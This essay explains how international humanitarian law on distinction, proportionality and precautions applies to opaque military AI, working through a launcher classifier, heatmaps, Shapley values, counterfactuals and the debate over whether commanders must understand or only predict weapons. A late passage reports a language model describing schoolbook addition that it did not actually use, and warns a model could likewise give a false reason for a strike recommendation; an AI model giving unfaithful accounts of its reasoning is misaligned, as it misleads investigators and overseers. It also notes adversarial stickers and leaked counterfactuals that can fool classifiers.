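# Explainability and Legal Accountability for Military AI under International Humanitarian Law

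## The rules on attacks and the AI systems they apply to

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its modern form rests on the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their 1977 protocols. It limits which weapons parties may use and whom and what they may attack. It holds states responsible for violations, and individuals too when the violations are serious.

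Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance footage, propose targets, plan supply and, in some weapons, select what to strike. Much of this software consists of neural networks, whose makers often cannot say why an input led to a particular output. Legal duties fall on people, and from this premise Lewis (2022), in *On ‘Responsible AI’ in War*, argues that people must be able to understand and assess any use of AI in armed conflict. The debate about explainability concerns what "understand" must mean here. Explainability is the degree to which a system's outputs come with reasons that people can grasp and use.

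### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts. Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction. The parties must always tell civilians apart from combatants, and civilian objects apart from military objectives, and they may aim their operations only at military objectives.

Article 51 applies this to people by prohibiting attacks directed at civilians, except while they take a direct part in hostilities. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, including any attack with a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective.

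Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A missile launcher is military by nature, but a burnt-out one fails the second condition if the attacker would gain nothing by destroying it. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and Article 52 contains a similar presumption for houses, schools, places of worship and other objects that normally serve civilian purposes.

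Proportionality limits attacks even on lawful targets. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no formula for comparing the two, so someone has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

Article 57, on precautions in attack, places most of its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not launch an attack that would be disproportionate. If it later becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, the attack must stop. Civilians must also receive effective advance warning of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit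 it.

Long before any attack, Article 36 also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty but conduct such reviews too. Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that customary international law requires it.

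### Whom the rules bind

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2024) counted 174 parties to Additional Protocol I in June 2024. Andorra joined a year later, according to the Dutch government's treaty register (Treaty Database, *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*). China, Russia, Ukraine, France and the United Kingdom are parties. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the protocol in December 1977 but have not ratified it, and Israel does not appear in the register.

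States outside the treaty are still subject to customary international law, which arises from a general and consistent practice that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation. A customary rule binds every state except those that persistently objected while it was forming. The core rules on attacks are customary. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) held that the ban on attacking civilians reflects custom in the case of Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo for almost two years. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) conclude from state practice, in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, that the proportionality rule is also customary, both in conflicts between states and in conflicts within a state. Their wider study for the ICRC also lists precautions in attack as a customary rule.

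Customary law is less certain than the treaty on some points, most clearly the presumption of civilian status. For decades the United States denied that custom contained any such presumption, and its military manual said so explicitly. The Department of Defense reversed this position in July 2023. Commanders must now presume that a person is a civilian if no information indicates otherwise, and the department regards the rule as customary. In the Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* (2024), James Schoettler, a law professor at Georgetown, doubts whether a department's manual can commit the whole government. The department has also reserved the right to change its reading. Commanders from states inside and outside the treaty therefore work under the same basic rules, but perhaps not with exactly the same instructions for doubtful cases.

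### The reasonable commander

Whether an attack was lawful depends on what the attacker could reasonably have concluded beforehand, so a civilian death does not by itself prove a violation. The standard formulation comes from the ICTY's trial judgment in *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003). To decide whether an attack was proportionate, the judges asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. They pointed to the wording of the treaty, which refers to "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage rather than to what happened.

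The principle that commanders should be judged on the information they had at the time predates Additional Protocol I. After the Second World War, an American tribunal tried the German general Lothar Rendulic for laying waste to northern Norway during his retreat. He had wrongly believed that Soviet forces were pursuing him. As the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* recounts, the judges considered the situation as it had appeared to him at the time and found that his conclusion might have been faulty but was not criminal. Several states included the same principle in their acceptance of Additional Protocol I. Austria's declaration in the Treaty Database makes the information "actually available" at the time of the decision determinative, and Australia's refers to the commander's assessment of information from all sources.

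Under this test, commanders are not responsible for missing facts that nobody could have known, but they are held strictly to account for how they act on the facts they have. An attack can fail the test even if it hits many soldiers. In one of the Sarajevo shellings, half of the victims were soldiers, and the ICTY still found that the attackers must have expected excessive harm to civilians. Commanders also cannot excuse an attack by ignorance they could have avoided, because Article 57 requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target first.

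The phrase "reasonable use of the information" is difficult to apply to AI. A target recommendation on a screen is information, but whether an officer used it reasonably depends on what the officer knew, or could feasibly have found out, about the software that produced it. A judgment about artillery in 1993 does not settle how much knowledge of the software is required.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

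Military AI falls roughly into two types. A decision-support system analyses data or recommends targets or actions, and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Buchan calls the division rather crude, and it blurs when an officer approves recommendations faster than anyone could check them. It is still useful because it identifies the last point at which a person decides. It is also easily overlooked. Yordanova, in *Artificial Intelligence and Armed Conflicts*, complains that the media use "AI" and "lethal autonomous weapons" as synonyms, when such weapons are only one military use of AI.

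Militaries have used decision-support software for decades. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, the United States used the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, but planners still gave the orders. Lewis says the tool made scheduling the transport of troops and supplies more efficient. Newer tools are much more closely involved in decisions about civilians. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon had cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and had developed an AI assistant to speed up work.

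The Swedish-French BONUS artillery shell is an example of an autonomous weapon. It releases two submunitions over the target area, which spin as they fall and scan the ground with infrared and laser sensors. If the readings match the stored profile of an armoured vehicle, the submunition fires a slug of metal down through the roof. If nothing matches, it destroys itself. The gun crew chooses the target area, within which each submunition selects a vehicle using its sensors and a fixed set of conditions.

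That process uses no machine learning, and neither do many autonomous weapons in service. They follow conditions that engineers wrote down and other engineers can read. Buchan cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that struck Iranian industrial equipment, as an early case of software that attacks autonomously. It also followed written conditions, and did damage only where it found controllers set up in a particular way. Autonomy and AI are therefore separate properties, since a weapon can be autonomous without using AI and a decision-support system can use AI without being autonomous. Governments have also not agreed on a definition of "autonomous weapon". *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats this lack of agreement as a critical gap now that the Pentagon is pushing AI into its weapons.

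### How a neural network learns

Written conditions work for a tank seen from directly above by an infrared sensor, but they work badly for a lorry-mounted launcher that is half hidden by trees and filmed at an angle from a moving drone. Nobody can list in advance how the launcher will appear in the footage. For such tasks, engineers use neural networks, which derive a rule from examples.

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. For an image, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂, … by adjustable numbers w₁, w₂, … called weights, adds the results and a constant b, and applies a fixed function f to the sum, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces a score, for example between 0 and 1. An image network commonly has millions of weights.

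Engineers do not choose these weights by hand. They typically begin with random values and a large stock of images that people have labelled "launcher" or "no launcher". The network computes a score for an image, and a formula turns the gap between score and label into an error E. Calculus then gives the slope of the error for each weight, that is, how much E would rise or fall if that one weight changed slightly. The training software moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

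new w = old w − η × (slope of E with respect to w)

where η sets the size of the step. After a great many repetitions the network scores most of the images correctly, and the engineers test it on images they had held back.

Nobody has to state a reason at any stage of this procedure. The labels specify which images should score high, but not why. If most of the launchers in the training images stood under camouflage netting, a network that responds to netting will do nearly as well as one that responds to launch tubes, and test images from the same footage will not reveal the difference. The engineers can inspect every weight and follow every multiplication, but they have no translation of that arithmetic into terms such as "tube" or "netting". This is what people mean when they call a neural network a black box. Armed forces often add a second layer of opacity, because they rarely disclose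 how they configure their sensors, data and algorithms. Lewis calls this combination of technical opacity and military secrecy a "double black box".

### A launcher classifier in two roles

Suppose an army trains such a network to mark mobile missile launchers in drone video. The software draws a box around each suspected launcher and shows a score beside it. An officer at a headquarters watches the feed. When a box appears with a score of 0.94, the officer can ask for another pass by the drone, compare the position with radio intercepts, look for people nearby, or leave the vehicle alone. The classifier is a decision-support system, and the officer decides upon the attack in the sense of Article 57.

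Later the army installs the same trained network in a small armed aircraft that circles over an area and dives on any object that scores above 0.9. The classifier is now part of an autonomous weapon. A commander still chooses the area, the hours and the threshold, but does so before any vehicle comes into view. Nobody will look at the frame that triggers the attack, so the commander has to judge in advance how the weapon will respond to everything it may encounter there, including farm lorries under netting.

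In either role, the score measures how closely an object resembles the training images labelled "launcher". It does not settle the legal question, because the test in Article 52 depends on military contribution and advantage. The score is also the same for a launcher in an empty field and one parked beside a clinic, so civilian harm has to be weighed separately.

What does the law require the officer, the commander, the lawyers who review the weapon and the investigators of a mistaken strike to understand about this network? If they understood all of that, would they also find out if the system was misaligned, pursuing something other than what its makers and users intended?

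## What explainability means

An explanation of an AI system tells someone why it produced a particular output or how it behaves in general. The international standard on AI terms, as quoted by the AI governance company Holistic AI, defines explainability as a system's capacity to convey the main factors behind its results in terms that people can understand. The definition doesn't specify which people, and a factor that helps an engineer may mean nothing to an artillery officer. People in military debates also confuse explainability with interpretability, predictability, reliability and traceability, although a system can have any of these properties and lack another.

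### Five properties of the launcher classifier

Interpretability is the degree to which people can directly understand a system's internal workings. The BONUS shell is easy to interpret because an engineer can read the conditions that make it fire. The launcher classifier is hard to interpret, but the army could make it more explainable by adding software that colours the parts of the image that raised the score. The officer would then have a limited explanation of the result, although nobody could read the network any better than before. Conversely, an engineer could follow a program of ten thousand written rules line by line, but those rules would be of no use to an officer with two minutes to decide.

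Sources differ on how to draw this distinction. The US standards agency NIST (2021) argues that interpretability and explainability are distinct requirements. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, describes a technical literature that uses "interpretability" for the operator's grasp of how a model reasons, and "explainability" for a clear account of how the model functions that need not cover every calculation. Arthur Holland Michel, who has written on military AI for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), prefers "understandability" because, Marijan reports, the word covers both ideas, takes account of what the person can understand, and does not suggest that the machine is an agent.

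Reliability is how consistently a system performs as intended, and NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists it separately from explainability and interpretability. If the classifier finds 97 of every 100 launchers in the test footage and rarely marks anything else, it is reliable in those conditions, even though it provides no explanation for its detections. Adding the colouring software could provide an explanation for every box the classifier draws, but the classifier could still miss half the launchers after snowfall.

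Predictability is how well people can foresee what a system will do in given conditions. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) divides it into a narrow sense, knowing the process by which the system works, and a broad sense, knowing the outcome of using it. An anti-personnel mine is predictable in the narrow sense because it explodes under anything above a certain weight. Even if it is highly reliable, it is very unpredictable in the broad sense because whoever lays it does not know who will step on it or when.

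The launcher classifier is harder to predict than the mine in one respect. It gives the same score each time it processes the same frame, but nobody can work out the score for a new vehicle without running the network. However, if its users know that it fails whenever a vehicle stands in snow, they can predict that failure and plan around it.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how a system was built and how it reached an output. The army might store every frame with its score, the software version, the threshold and the officer's response. An investigator could establish that the network gave a vehicle a score of 0.94 at 06:12 and that the officer approved the strike forty seconds later. The records would not show why the score was 0.94. Marijan quotes an Israeli colonel who is sometimes "satisfied with traceability, not explainability", so long as he understands the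 critical parts of the process and can monitor it.

### Unpredictable software and unpredictable surroundings

Holland Michel distinguishes two kinds of unpredictability in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, his 2020 report for UNIDIR. Technical unpredictability is uncertainty about whether a system will perform as its testing and training data suggest. Operational unpredictability is uncertainty about what it will do on a particular mission, because its users do not know what it will encounter. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, quotes Holland Michel's example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Even if the drone works exactly as designed, its operators cannot know in advance which way it will turn, because they have not seen the tunnels.

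Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels, and of a simple program with one fixed response to every input. On this view, users need to be able to say what the system will do if it meets a given situation. That seems right, but even this conditional prediction is hard with a neural network.

The armed aircraft that carries the launcher classifier has both problems. Its commander cannot know whether a convoy of farm lorries will enter the search area this afternoon. This is operational unpredictability. A smaller area or a shorter flight reduces it, but an explanation of the network would not tell the commander about the convoy. If the classifier then gives a lorry under netting a score of 0.95, and nobody had realised that netting mattered, the unpredictability is technical. An explanation could have helped here, because engineers who saw that the network depended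 on netting could have retrained it.

Technical unpredictability grows under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of training or testing. Marijan gives the example of a reconnaissance system that performed well in Ukraine and is then used in a desert. Holland Michel (2021) adds in *Known Unknowns* that some failures of this type are inevitable but impossible to anticipate. Commanders can therefore know that such failures will happen without knowing what form they will take. In *Mystery Machines*, its announcement of the 2020 report, UNIDIR said that nobody had clarified how much predictability and understandability existing law requires, or how to measure them.

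### Who wants an explanation, and when

An explanation can be local, covering one output, such as the 0.94 that the officer sees beside a box, or global, covering the system as a whole, including what generally raises its scores and where it tends to fail. Many local explanations do not necessarily amount to a global one, because the next vehicle may be parked in a way that none of the others was.

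Timing also matters. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) groups the legal duties that opaque systems affect by whether they arise during development, before deployment or after it. The international standards bodies' technical specification on explainability (ISO/IEC, 2025) lists separate aims for developers, users, auditors and authorities, and gives guidance for each stage of a system's life. Four audiences matter most for military purposes.

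An engineer mostly wants global explanations before the system enters service, and local ones after something has gone wrong. If the heatmaps for a hundred test images all highlight netting, the engineer can collect pictures of launchers without netting, and of lorries with it, and retrain the network. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey by Bhatt and colleagues, which found that organisations often kept explanations for internal troubleshooting and did not show them to users. Wood expects the same of armed forces and thinks explanations help designers far more than the people who deploy a weapon.

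The lawyer who reviews a weapon also works before it is used, but wants to know in which circumstances it could not distinguish launchers from civilian vehicles, so as to forbid it or restrict it to places where those circumstances do not arise. A heatmap of one successful detection is almost useless for this. The first question for lawyers listed in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) is whether an AI process can count as discriminating at all if nobody can explain its outcome.

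The explanation a commander wants depends on the classifier's role. The officer watching the drone feed wants a local explanation within seconds to decide whether to approve the target, reject it or send the drone round again. A commander who launches the armed aircraft needs a global explanation beforehand, in terms of terrain, season and traffic. Once the aircraft is on its own, nobody can read an explanation. Wood adds that writing the explanations out in advance would not help, since a list covering every angle, temperature and light would be too long to use, and a shorter one would leave out cases the weapon may encounter.

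Marijan argues that accountability after the harm requires some explainability, to establish whether the system malfunctioned or a person made the decision that led to the crime. An investigator would want to rerun the network on the original frame, which is possible only if the army has kept the frame and the same version of the software. If the engineers have since retrained the network, an accurate explanation of the new version may be irrelevant. Investigators also need to know what the officer saw at the time, because the officer is legally judged on that information, not on an analysis produced six months later.

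### Heatmaps

A heatmap, also called a saliency map, is a coloured layer over an image that marks the regions that most affected the score. One way to make it is to cover things up. RISE, a method from 2018, works as follows:

1. The software hides randomly chosen parts of the image and runs the network on what remains.
2. It records the score and repeats the procedure thousands of times with different parts hidden.
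3. For each point in the image, it averages the scores from the runs in which that point was visible.
4. It colours the points with high averages red and those with low averages blue.

If the score drops sharply whenever the launch tubes are hidden, the tubes appear red. Unlike RISE, a slightly older method called Grad-CAM needs access to the inside of the network. A late layer of the network produces grids of numbers for the image, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how steeply the score would rise if the numbers in each grid increased, weights the grids accordingly, adds them together and stretches the result over the picture.

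*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, shows how an explanation could help an officer. In its example, a submarine's software cannot determine whether a vessel is civilian or military. It gives 28% to "training ship", which the paper classes as rather civilian, and 20% to "patrol boat". A RISE heatmap shows that the military score comes from an object at the bow. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon and orders the submarine to dive out of the way.

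The heatmaps are real outputs, but the photograph was chosen to suit the story, and no real officer took part. The example also depends on the officer knowing what a harpoon looks like, because the heatmap only showed where to look.

### Shapley values

Heatmaps suit images, but when a score combines several kinds of information, engineers often use Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised these in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game fairly among cooperating players. Here the players are the input features and the winnings are the score.

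Suppose the army gives the launcher classifier a second input, the vehicle's location, because analysts have noticed where launchers tend to park. The engineers want to know how much of one vehicle's 0.9 score comes from its shape and how much from its location, so they run the classifier with each feature present or absent. The score is 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with shape alone, 0.6 with location alone and 0.9 with both. They then add the features one at a time, in both orders, and note how much each raises the score.

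| Order | Gain from shape | Gain from location |
|---|---|---|
| Shape first, then location | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Location first, then shape | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.4 |

In general, if v(S) is the score when only the features in the set S are present, the Shapley value of feature i is the average of

v(S with i added) − v(S)

over all orders in which the features could arrive, S being the features that came before i. The values always add up to the difference between the full score and the starting score, here 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 − 0.2.

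The order made no difference in this example, but it often does. If the score had stayed at 0.2 with either feature alone and jumped to 0.9 with both, each feature would have raised the score by 0 when it came first and by 0.7 when it came second. Each would then be assigned the average, 0.35. An officer who saw a value of 0.35 for shape would not learn that shape alone had no effect on the score.

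The method has two practical difficulties. First, twenty features have more than a million combinations, so the software usually tries a sample and estimates the rest. Second, a classifier cannot run with the location left blank, so the engineers have to substitute something, such as an average over other positions, and the values change with their choice. A wooded ridge where launchers hide will look very important if the comparison positions are all on open farmland, but hardly important if they are all on similar ridges.

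A score that rests more on location than on shape can be sound. If launchers have used the same clearing every night for a month and nobody else goes there, location is good evidence. But that evidence applies equally to every vehicle in the clearing. A farm lorry there would start from 0.6 before the network had found anything about it that resembled a launcher. The vehicle on the screen would have scored 0.5 on its shape alone.

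The officer may also be counting the same intelligence twice. If radio intercepts led the analysts to mark the clearing, the score already reflects them, and they cannot also confirm it. The officer should check how old the location data are and who else uses the clearing, and look for something that identifies this particular vehicle. Article 52's mention of location does not resolve the problem. A mountain pass can be a military objective because of where it is, whereas the classifier uses location as a clue to what the vehicle is.

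### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example "without the netting, this vehicle would have scored 0.4". To produce one, engineers set a target, such as any score below 0.9, and a program searches for the smallest change to the input that would meet the target. These explanations are easy to understand and useful to a lawyer who wants to know what separates the vehicles the weapon attacks from those it doesn't.

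There is rarely only one counterfactual. The score might also have dropped if the lorry had been shorter or had faced north, and the program reports whichever change is smallest by the measure its designers chose. In images, the smallest change may be a faint alteration of pixels that means nothing to a person. The ICRC describes how researchers put small stickers on a stop sign and caused an image-recognition system for self-driving cars to mistake it for a speed limit sign. An enemy who obtained the counterfactuals for a targeting system could use them to fool it.

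### Models simple enough to read

Another approach is to avoid black-box models altogether. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that engineers should build models people can read directly wherever a decision deeply affects people's lives. Her main example comes from American courts, where judges use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that a model of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. She also worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The predictions improved because the team could read its models, notice errors in the data and correct them.

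Rudin calls it a myth that a model must lose accuracy to be interpretable. Kwik and Van Engers assume that weapons do involve this trade-off, and that complex tasks in changing surroundings push armed forces towards opaque models that perform better. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Rudin's strongest evidence concerns tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and convictions. She accepts that neural networks have brought major gains in image processing, though she thinks engineers can make them somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy.

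Much military software falls in between. In the worked example, the army could let a neural network decide whether the vehicle has the shape of a launcher, then combine the evidence using a readable rule that starts at 0.2 and adds 0.3 for shape and 0.4 for location. The officer would not need a Shapley calculation, and a lawyer could object to the 0.4 for location. Only the shape detector would remain a black box. *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports a proposal by Rudin that would make this sort of design hard to avoid, because nobody could use a black box for a high-stakes decision without proving that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists.

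### Reasons written by a language model

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can state reasons in ordinary sentences. They produce text one fragment at a time, each based on everything before it. An army could connect one to the classifier, feed it the scores and the intelligence reports, and have it write: "Probable launcher. The vehicle has four tubes and matches a report from last night." If the officer asks why the software discounted the nearby farm, the model also produces that answer one fragment at a time.

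This form of explanation is the most convenient and the hardest to assess. The sentence about last night's report is useful if the report exists, because the officer can open it, but that doesn't show whether the report influenced the recommendation. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and projectvail notes in *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance* that some people take this as evidence that such models are more explainable. The written steps can affect the answer, since the model processes them as input, but they may omit other things that affected it.

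### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. A person reading an explanation on a screen usually cannot tell whether it is faithful or merely plausible.

Rudin shows how little a heatmap may convey. She prints a photograph of a dog with two heatmaps from the same network, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The two maps look almost the same. Heatmaps tend to highlight edges, and the dog's outline is there whichever label is being explained. Each map may correctly show where the network found its evidence, but neither shows why the network's output was "husky" rather than another label. People who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing, and Rudin objects that researchers often publish only the map for the correct label.

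Before relying on the heatmap for "launcher", an officer should ask for the heatmap for "lorry". If the two heatmaps match, they provide no reason to choose one label over the other.

Rudin also objects to explanations that come from a second, simpler model trained to imitate the black box. If the imitation matches the original 90% of the time, its explanations are wrong for the remaining tenth, and the user does not know which tenth. Even an imitation that predicts the original's outputs well may work differently. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that used race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history in the data. Similarly, a simple model might match the launcher classifier by relying on military roads when the network actually responds to netting,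 which is common along those roads. Rudin would rather call such results "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

When Rudin wrote in 2018, researchers were already looking for ways to test faithfulness. That year, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random numbers and generated the heatmaps again. A faithful heatmap should have changed substantially, because the random weights contained nothing the network had learned. Some methods produced much the same heatmaps, while Grad-CAM's changed and so passed the test. A more direct test is to erase the region that a heatmap marks as important and see whether the network's score drops.

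A language model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it reached that answer. By 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had traced some of the steps one model used to add 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described adding the units and carrying the one, as taught in schools. That explanation was clear, but the model had not used that method. An investigator who asks a language model why it recommended a strike could get a similarly false explanation and be unable to tell from the wording.

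## Must a commander understand a weapon or only predict its effects?

Nobody can read an explanation once the armed aircraft is on its own, so its commander must already know at launch what the law requires a commander to know. Scholars disagree about what that is. Some hold that a commander must partly understand how the weapon makes its choices. Others think it is enough to know what the weapon will do, just as a gunner can know where a shell will land without being able to calculate air resistance.

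### The argument from foreseeability

Kwik and Van Engers make a detailed legal case for understanding. In outline, it has five steps:

1. The rules on proportionality and precautions turn on the harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause.
2. Nobody can expect a result without some means of foreseeing it.
3. To foresee what a weapon will do, its user needs some understanding of how the circumstances of the attack affect it.
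4. Fully opaque AI leaves the user without that understanding.
5. A state that attacks with fully opaque AI may therefore be breaking the law.

Kwik and Van Engers find no rule in IHL against opaque AI as such. They say only that one could argue that a state cannot use fully opaque systems and still meet all its obligations. They also note that opacity comes in degrees, since some black boxes allow at least a rough ranking of the factors that matter. Few armed forces would buy a weapon they knew nothing about, so the practical force of the argument depends on how much a commander needs to understand.

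The starting point is sound because the law judges attackers by what they could reasonably have expected before the attack. Kwik and Van Engers read this as requiring attackers to consider the available intelligence, the characteristics of each weapon they could use, and anything in the surroundings that might affect the weapon's accuracy.

A person can expect an effect without being able to foresee each instance of it. A doctor, for example, can expect a drug to cause a rash in one patient in fifty without knowing which patients will get it or how the drug causes it. A commander who has the results of a thousand realistic trials can form the same kind of expectation about a weapon, even if its workings are opaque. It is harder to say whether a frequency is a good enough basis for one particular attack.

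Kwik and Van Engers think the commander must also be able to relate the weapon to the place and moment of its use. For a conventional weapon this means considering wind, visibility and distance, which soldiers have a feel for. A commander using an AI weapon must consider less familiar things, such as how many other people and vehicles are nearby, whether they are friendly, hostile or indifferent, and how the enemy might try to deceive the software.

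They concede that no commander can audit an algorithm in the field while lives are at stake, and that it would be unreasonable to demand this. The commander needs "a reasonable understanding of how the capability will work in that situation". Knowing how inputs affect outputs would probably be enough. Engineers and reviewers should work this out beforehand and pass it on to the commander, if necessary as plain instructions about when not to use the weapon.

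One example is the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Analysts later traced the failure partly to the design phase, when too little effort went into finding the system's weaknesses. The operators therefore didn't know about weaknesses they could have worked around. They lacked predictions of the conditions in which Patriot was likely to go wrong.

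The claim that opaque AI rules out understanding is the weakest step in the argument. If a reasonable understanding means knowing how inputs affect outputs, people can get some of it by testing a black box. But testing doesn't show how the weapon will respond to situations nobody tested, and Kwik and Van Engers quote two computer scientists who say that nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail.

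The legal writing that Kwik and Van Engers draw on contains two conflicting standards. One would treat a weapon as uncontrollable, and so unlawful, if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably. Read strictly, this would exclude almost every neural network from open battlefields. The other accepts that no weapon has ever been perfectly accurate and that an isolated malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful, so it would allow any network with a good enough record. Kwik and Van Engers ask governments to consider what figure would be acceptable, which suggests they don't think the law already sets one.

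Even so, a commander should not use a weapon in conditions for which nobody has a sound basis for predicting its behaviour. This narrower limit concerns prediction, so a critic of explainability could accept it.

### Wood's case for prediction

Official papers put the two standards side by side without choosing between them. A working paper for states that discuss autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW, 2019) calls predictability and reliability essential for compliance with IHL. The ICRC (2026) goes further and wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict "or" explain. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026), in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, quote the same ICRC paper with "and" in place of "or". (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon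 systems.)

The choice between "or" and "and" could decide whether a weapon is legal. Read literally, a ban worded with "or" covers only weapons that people can neither understand, predict, nor explain. With "and", it would also cover a weapon that people could predict very well but not explain. The ICRC may not have intended the distinction, but a treaty would have to choose between the two wordings.

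Wood thinks a commander only needs to be able to predict what a weapon will do. He begins with two weapons already in service. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, and the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles select targets mainly by their speed and heading. Soldiers learn when these weapons work and when they don't, and act accordingly. Knowing the reasons may help them learn faster, but they don't need to know enough to design or repair the weapons.

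Wood applies the same standard to neural networks, and adds that opacity sometimes does little harm. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, AI pilots reliably outperformed human pilots in several aspects of close-range air combat. Nobody could fully explain some of their manoeuvres, but Wood sees little risk that an AI pilot would pick the wrong target in a fight between two jets.

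Wood values explanations mainly as an aid to designing and repairing weapons, and sees no use for them during an unsupervised mission. They might help a person who is supervising, but he expects problems. An explanation short enough to read in combat will leave out many of the factors behind a decision, possibly including the one that is wrong. A complete explanation would take too long and might require the soldier to be a computer scientist. Operators who have watched a system do well may also come to read its explanations as justifications and miss a faulty one.

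Wood worries even more about what explanations might do to training. An army could come to believe that someone who has trained on one explainable system can switch to another, or that anyone who reads explanations carefully can run a system without knowing it well. Commanders might also treat explainability as a formality to complete before using a weapon. In each case, the army would neglect what he considers most important, having someone who has worked with the particular system for a long time and knows when to distrust it.

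In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had the advanced Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Wood argues that Aegis was not opaque in principle and that modern methods could have made it explainable, but that this would not have addressed the causes of the mistake, which were the crew's excessive trust in the system, its poor interface, and bad communication between the units involved.

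The case supports Wood's claim that people can misuse a system even when its software is open to inspection. It doesn't show that knowledge of the software is unnecessary, because one crew can fail through poor teamwork and another, like the Patriot operators, because nobody had told them what errors their weapon made. The case also shows how easily people can mistake a civilian aircraft for a fighter, so Wood seems somewhat overconfident about AI in air combat outside an arranged duel.

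### Handlers and dogs

Wood compares military AI to assault dogs. An army trains such a dog at length and pairs it with one handler. Nobody can read the dog's mind, but its behavior is generally predictable, and the handler knows when it might not be. The law of armed conflict has a gap for animals, but Wood finds it reasonable to hold the handler responsible for mistakes. An animal psychologist might be better at explaining why dogs attack but worse than the handler at predicting what this dog will do.

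Wood also gives the example of his own dog, Buddy. He can tell apart at least six kinds of sniffing, including when Buddy is looking for a place to relieve himself, when there might be food, and when there certainly is food and Buddy wants to reach it before he can be stopped. A written description of these differences would be of little use to a stranger. Someone told that Buddy sniffs faster when he has found food would have to ask "faster than what?" Wood wants soldiers to become handlers who know their AI systems in this way, ideally by training alongside them from the beginning.

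People can predict well without being able to say how. A crew that has watched a launcher classifier for six months may know that it flags too many objects in quarries as launchers long before an engineer finds out why.

The comparison has limits, and Wood acknowledges that animals and AI differ in many ways. A frightened dog usually looks frightened, but a network that has misread an image may still report a confidence score of 0.97. A dog is also the same animal at work as it was in training, whereas a software update can change every weight in a network overnight, leaving the handler with experience of a system that no longer exists. Many loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, destroy themselves when they strike it, so familiarity would have to come from simulations or from other copies.

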